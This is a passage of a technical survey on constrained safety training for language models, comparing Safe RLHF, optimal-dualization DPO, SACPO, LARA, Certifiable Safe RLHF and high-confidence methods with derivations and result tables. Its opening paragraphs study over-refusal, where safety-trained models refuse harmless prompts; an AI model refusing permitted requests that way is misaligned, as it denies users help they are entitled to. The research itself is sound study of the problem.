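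Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report an experiment in *BSO* that is consistent with this. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model using fixed penalties between 5 and 50 on unsafe responses. A penalty of 30 gave the best balance of safety and helpfulness. At 40 and above, the model became more cautious and its helpfulness score fell, with no further gain in safety. In theory, a higher penalty should only have made unsafe responses rarer. But the experiment didn't measure refusals of harmless prompts, and large penalties also make the method's training numerically unstable.

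Sources disagree about how much over-refusal comes from the training method. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes it as a possible side effect of stronger safety training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, says that blaming the training method is inaccurate and that such refusals have become less prominent since 2023, when several models rejected innocent questions containing words like "kill". The XSTest results partly support the textbook, since models trained under safety constraints with Safe RLHF and SACPO refused few harmless prompts. But *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) notes that existing remedies do little to explain why models trained on correct safety labels still refuse harmless requests.

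Training a model to examine requests more closely can reduce over-refusal. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) describes training in which the model's reasoning explores how to produce an unsafe response, while a competing objective keeps the final answer safe. This exploration helped the model tell harmful prompts from harmless ones and reduced over-refusal. A more direct approach within constrained training is to set a separate limit on refusals of harmless prompts, as Han did. RePO has no such limit, so only the reward model discourages needless refusals.

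## Preference optimization with a multiplier computed in advance or a fixed penalty

Safe RLHF adjusts its multiplier λ while the language model trains, so cost and multiplier can oscillate. With a KL penalty, a formula gives the best policy for every value of λ once the reward model, the cost model and the KL weight β are fixed. In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) use this to find the optimal multiplier λ* before training, then train the model once. Other methods use a penalty chosen by hand. Both approaches avoid oscillation from multiplier updates, but neither corrects a wrong λ during training.

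### A formula for the best policy

Take one prompt and hold λ fixed. Training maximizes the average of r − λ(c − d) minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model π_ref, where r and c are a response's reward and cost. Define

π_λ(y) = π_ref(y)·exp((r(y) − λc(y))/β)/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rewriting the objective in terms of π_λ turns it into

β ln Z + λd − β·KL(π ‖ π_λ).

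Only the last term depends on the policy π, and it is largest when π equals π_λ, where it is zero. So π_λ is the best policy for this λ. Averaging the other two terms over prompts gives the dual function,

D(λ) = β × (the average of ln Z) + λd,

and λ* is the value that minimizes it. The slope of D is d minus the average cost of π_λ. Its second derivative is the variance of cost among π_λ's responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β. A variance is never negative, so D is convex, and raising λ never raises the best policy's average cost. To find λ*, one only has to search for the point where that cost equals d.

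Suppose β = 1 and the reference model gives two responses with equal probability. The risky one has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the safe one has a reward of 0 and a cost of −1. The average cost may be at most 0. The responses' weights under π_λ are proportional to e^(1−λ) and e^λ, so the average cost is tanh(½ − λ). It is 0.46 at λ = 0, −0.46 at λ = 1, and zero at λ* = 0.5. At λ*, the two responses are equally likely, so the best policy is the reference model, and half its responses still have a positive cost. The formula solves the average-cost problem exactly, but its solution still allows the safety compensation that RePO was meant to remove.

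The KL penalty's curvature leaves exactly one best policy for each λ, so knowing λ* is enough to find the policy, unlike in the earlier linear example.

### Solving for λ from saved responses

Huang and colleagues estimate the cost of π_λ without training it. They sampled 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from the reproduction of Alpaca-7B and scored them with Safe RLHF's reward and cost models. For any candidate λ, they estimate the cost by averaging the responses' costs, weighted by exp((r − λc)/β). They then adjust λ by gradient steps. This takes little compute because λ is a single number and the saved scores can be reused for other values of β and other limits.

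Training uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses without a reinforcement-learning loop. DPO applies the same formula in reverse. If a policy is the best one for some score, that score equals β ln(π/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt. DPO therefore uses β ln(π/π_ref) as the model's implicit score and trains the model so that preferred responses have higher implicit scores than rejected ones. In MoCAN, the main version of the method, an algorithm labels a response as preferred with probability σ(its r − λ*c minus the other response's), so λ* affects training only through the labels.

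A second version, PECAN, needs no reward or cost model. It first trains one model on helpfulness preferences and another on safety preferences, and uses their log-probabilities as scores. PECAN did slightly worse when GPT-4 compared the responses, and Huang and colleagues found that its scores predicted human preferences less reliably.

The experiments used MoCAN with β = 0.1 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Each model took about 15 hours on one GPU. The constraint was a minimum improvement in average safety score (the negative of cost) over the reference model. The table shows six of the eight values of λ tested.

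| λ | Predicted improvement | Measured, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight intervals contain the prediction, and in the other two, at λ = 0.5 and 0.9, the trained model was a little safer than predicted. This is good evidence that one round of training can bring a model close to a chosen limit. But the same cost model was used both to make the predictions and to score the results, so the test doesn't check for errors in the cost model.

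### When λ is wrong

Too few saved responses per prompt make λ too high. If the limit in the two-response example is tightened to −0.5, the correct λ is 1.05. With only two saved responses per prompt, a quarter of the prompts have two risky responses, and no weighting can lower the cost on those prompts. The estimated average cost therefore stays above −0.5 for every λ, and the search never ends. With four responses per prompt, the search gives λ = 1.24, and the trained model would have an average cost of −0.63, which is safer than required. Huang and colleagues also found that λ came out too high with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially for strict limits, while about 600 prompts were enough.

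A small β makes any error in λ more serious. In the example with a limit of zero, the average cost is tanh((½ − λ)/β). If λ is 0.4 instead of 0.5, the average cost is 0.10 at β = 1 but 0.76 at β = 0.1. A multiplier that responded to measured cost would correct the error during training.

Huang and colleagues prove a bound on the violation caused by errors in the safety scores. The bound grows with the size of the errors and with the distance between the trained model and the reference model. Because their limit compares these two models, an error that shifts all the scores for a prompt by the same amount cancels out, which it wouldn't under an absolute limit such as Han's.

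*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same calculation without training the language model. Its method, LARA, samples several responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest r − λ*c. With Llama-3.2-3B, λ* was 0.6. Lower values exceeded the cost limit, and higher ones met it but made responses less helpful. This selection rule favors the highest-scoring response more strongly than π_λ does. In the two-response example at λ = 0.45, choosing the best of four samples would return the risky response about 94% of the time, compared with 52% under π_λ. A λ* from the formula may therefore not meet the limit exactly under this rule.

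The paper also bounds the error in λ, but the bound is too loose to guide the choice of sample size. In the two-response example, with a search range from 0 to 1, getting just one term of the bound below 0.1 would take about 240 million responses per prompt. A more practical suggestion is to recalculate λ on many random resamples of the calibration prompts and use one of the higher values to provide a safety margin.

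Changing λ from 0 to 0.6 or 2.0 made little difference to GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the responses. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models used in evaluation. Another possibility is that λ changed the cost scores more than it changed real harmfulness.

### Separate steps for helpfulness and safety in SACPO

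The exponential in π_λ can be split in two. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, use this to train for helpfulness and safety one after the other. Their method, SACPO, first trains a model π_r on helpfulness with KL weight β. It then trains on safety, with π_r as the new reference model and a KL weight of β/λ. With the right λ, the result is

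π*(y) ∝ π_r(y)·exp(−λ*c(y)/β),

which is the same policy as before. In the two-response example, the helpfulness step raises the risky response to 73%. The safety step multiplies its probability by e^(−½) and the safe response's by e^(½), which brings both back to 50%.

The two steps can use different prompts, kinds of labels and training methods, and in theory their order doesn't matter. For SACPO, Wachi and colleagues tried many values of β/λ by hand instead of calculating λ, because they consider evaluations of a language model too noisy to update λ during training. Training therefore never uses the limit, and a value that suits one model may not suit another, which may explain SACPO's poor safety on Llama in Peng and colleagues' tests.

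Wachi and colleagues' theory also implies that λ needs to be accurate, because their bounds on lost reward and violation contain a factor that grows exponentially with the error in λ divided by β. If the scores' weights have a maximum size of 1 and β is 0.1, an error of 0.1 in λ multiplies this factor by about 7, and an error of 0.5 multiplies it by about 22,000.

A variant called P-SACPO avoids training a new model for each λ. It trains one safety step with a deliberately large λ, then averages the network weights of that model and the helpfulness-only model. There is reason to expect this to work, because averaging the two models' log-probabilities, with a share q for the safer one, would give exactly the best policy for q times the large λ. Averaging network weights only approximates this, and choosing q still requires testing the merged models.

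The experiments used the Alpaca-7B model and the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. GPT-4 judged helpfulness on 129 ordinary prompts and safety on 83 prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers. Models trained with DPO, first on helpfulness and then on safety, did better than Safe RLHF on both measures. The helpfulness step also worked with KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad, but using KTO for the safety step gave much worse results. Reversing the order usually made little difference, but the gap was noticeable when β/λ was 0.01. Wachi and colleagues suspect that the network or the optimization falls short of the theoretical solution in that case.

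### A fixed penalty on the excess

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, keep PPO but replace the multiplier with a constant. They maximize

J_R − λ·max(0, J_C − d),

plus the usual KL term. Unlike RePO's penalty, this one applies to the average cost, so it still allows safety compensation.

Under their theorem, the violation is at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible size of a reward. By this rule, zero violation would require an infinite penalty. The proof assumes that the best allowed policy has a reward of at least zero, and the rule can fail if rewards can be negative. Suppose λ = 1/ε, a safe response has a reward of −1, and an unsafe one has a reward of 1 and exceeds the limit by 1.5ε. The unsafe response scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which beats the safe response. Doubling the required λ repairs the proof.

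The standard theory of exact penalties gives a stronger result. Let R* be the highest KL-penalized return of any policy within the limit. When the duality gap is zero, J_R − λ*(J_C − d) is at most R* for every policy. A policy that exceeds the limit by v therefore has a penalized score of at most R* − (λ − λ*)v. For any fixed λ above λ*, this is less than R*, so the policy with the highest penalized score stays within the limit.

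A finite penalty is therefore enough whenever λ* is finite, and Wachi and colleagues give an upper bound on λ*. If some policy is inside the limit by ξ, then λ* is at most the best allowed return minus that policy's return, divided by ξ. In the two-response example, the policy that always gives the safe response is inside the limit by 1 and has a return of −0.69 after the KL penalty. The best allowed return is 0.5, so any penalty above 1.19 is certain to be enough, though the true λ* is 0.5.

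A penalty far above λ* is harmless in theory, but with finite steps it can push the policy far inside the limit. Without the division by 1 + λ, RePO's penalty did this in the small problem.

Pandit and colleagues found that a high penalty can also make a language model less helpful. With λ fixed at 30, all responses were safe by their cost model, including those to jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around safety training), but many had much lower helpfulness scores. When λ varied between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreak prompts remained unsafe. The two settings differ in both the size of λ and whether it is fixed, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

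They also replaced Safe RLHF's cost model with a version of Llama-2-7B-chat fine-tuned on 2,500 responses labeled safe or unsafe but not ranked. They argue that rankings can push a safe response's score above zero just because it is slightly riskier than another safe response. On 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF model, the new cost model marked 786 as safe, and human reviewers agreed on 714 of these. Safe RLHF's cost model marked only 94 of the 1,000 as safe. In Peng and colleagues' tests, the cost model marked more than 90% of a Safe RLHF model's responses as safe. The prompts differed, but a gap this wide could also come from reading the score with the wrong threshold or sign.

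People compared the finished models on 1,172 prompts. Win rates count a tie as half a win.

| Certifiable Safe RLHF against | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 54.4% | 59.5% |
| SACPO | 60.0% | 51.9% |
| P-SACPO | 57.4% | 51.3% |

The harmlessness advantage over SACPO and P-SACPO is small, and 948 of the 1,172 comparisons with P-SACPO were ties. Since the cost model and the penalty changed together, the results don't show that a fixed penalty is better than a multiplier. Pandit and colleagues leave separating the two effects to future work.

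### A safety margin and a test of the finished model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* keeps a multiplier that changes during training but adds two safeguards. Training must satisfy

(average cost) + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ d,

where K depends on the batch size, the size of a held-out test set and the chosen failure probability δ. The finished model then answers the held-out prompts. The algorithm releases the model only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost, calculated with Student's t-test, is within the limit. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution. The chance of releasing a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit is then at most δ, provided the averages are roughly normal and the prompts in use resemble those in the test.

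The test catches a policy that happens to be over the limit when training stops, so oscillation leads to a rejected model instead of an unsafe one. If developers keep retraining and reusing the same test set, the protection weakens. With δ = 10%, if seven unsafe models each had a 10% chance of passing, there would be a 52% chance that at least one passed.

Most of the overconservatism comes from the training margin. For example, if costs have a standard deviation of 5, batches contain 128 responses, the test set has 4,000 and δ is 10%, the paper's recommended settings set the training target for average cost about 2.5 below the limit. Passing the test requires an average only about 0.1 below it.

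In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B, 1,000 training prompts and δ = 10%, every model passed the test and none was unsafe. Zero failures in 30 trials is consistent with any true failure rate up to about 10%, so the result barely supports the guarantee. It also doesn't show how the test performs on unsafe models. With Llama-3.2-3B, the method met limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, while Safe RLHF failed at −9 and −12, but each limit had only one trial. GPT-4 rated the new method's responses more helpful than Safe RLHF's on 55 of 100 prompts and less helpful on 30, so the extra caution did not visibly reduce helpfulness there.

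The larger weakness is that the limit is hard to interpret. The paper trained its cost model on rankings alone, and Dai and colleagues had found that the sign of such a model's score is a poor guide to safety. The guarantee therefore covers an average score whose zero point has no clear meaning.

### Solving for λ again after each round

A compromise is to train the model to completion with one λ, measure its cost, adjust λ and train again. Huang and colleagues describe an earlier method, constrained DPO, that does this. They object that each update of λ requires another round of training and that the method doesn't keep λ from going negative. Li and colleagues, whose own method uses optimistic updates, describe a 2025 method that also alternates between optimizing the network's parameters and updating λ.

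Measuring the trained model corrects for errors that don't show up in saved reference responses, such as a network that falls short of π_λ. It also brings back a feedback loop that can oscillate, although the policy no longer lags behind λ. In the two-response example, a multiplier step of size α multiplies a small error in λ by 1 − α/β. The error shrinks steadily if α is below β, and shrinks while changing sign each round if α is between β and 2β. Above 2β, λ oscillates permanently. At β = 0.1, this happens with a step size of 0.25, since the limit is 0.2.

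Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, reduce the memory this approach needs. They first train a model on helpfulness preferences with DPO, then use it as the source of reward information while training the constrained model, so they train two models instead of three. They prove bounds on lost reward and constraint violation. In the basic version, these bounds depend on how well the preference data cover the relevant responses. An extended version collects new responses during training to remove that dependence.
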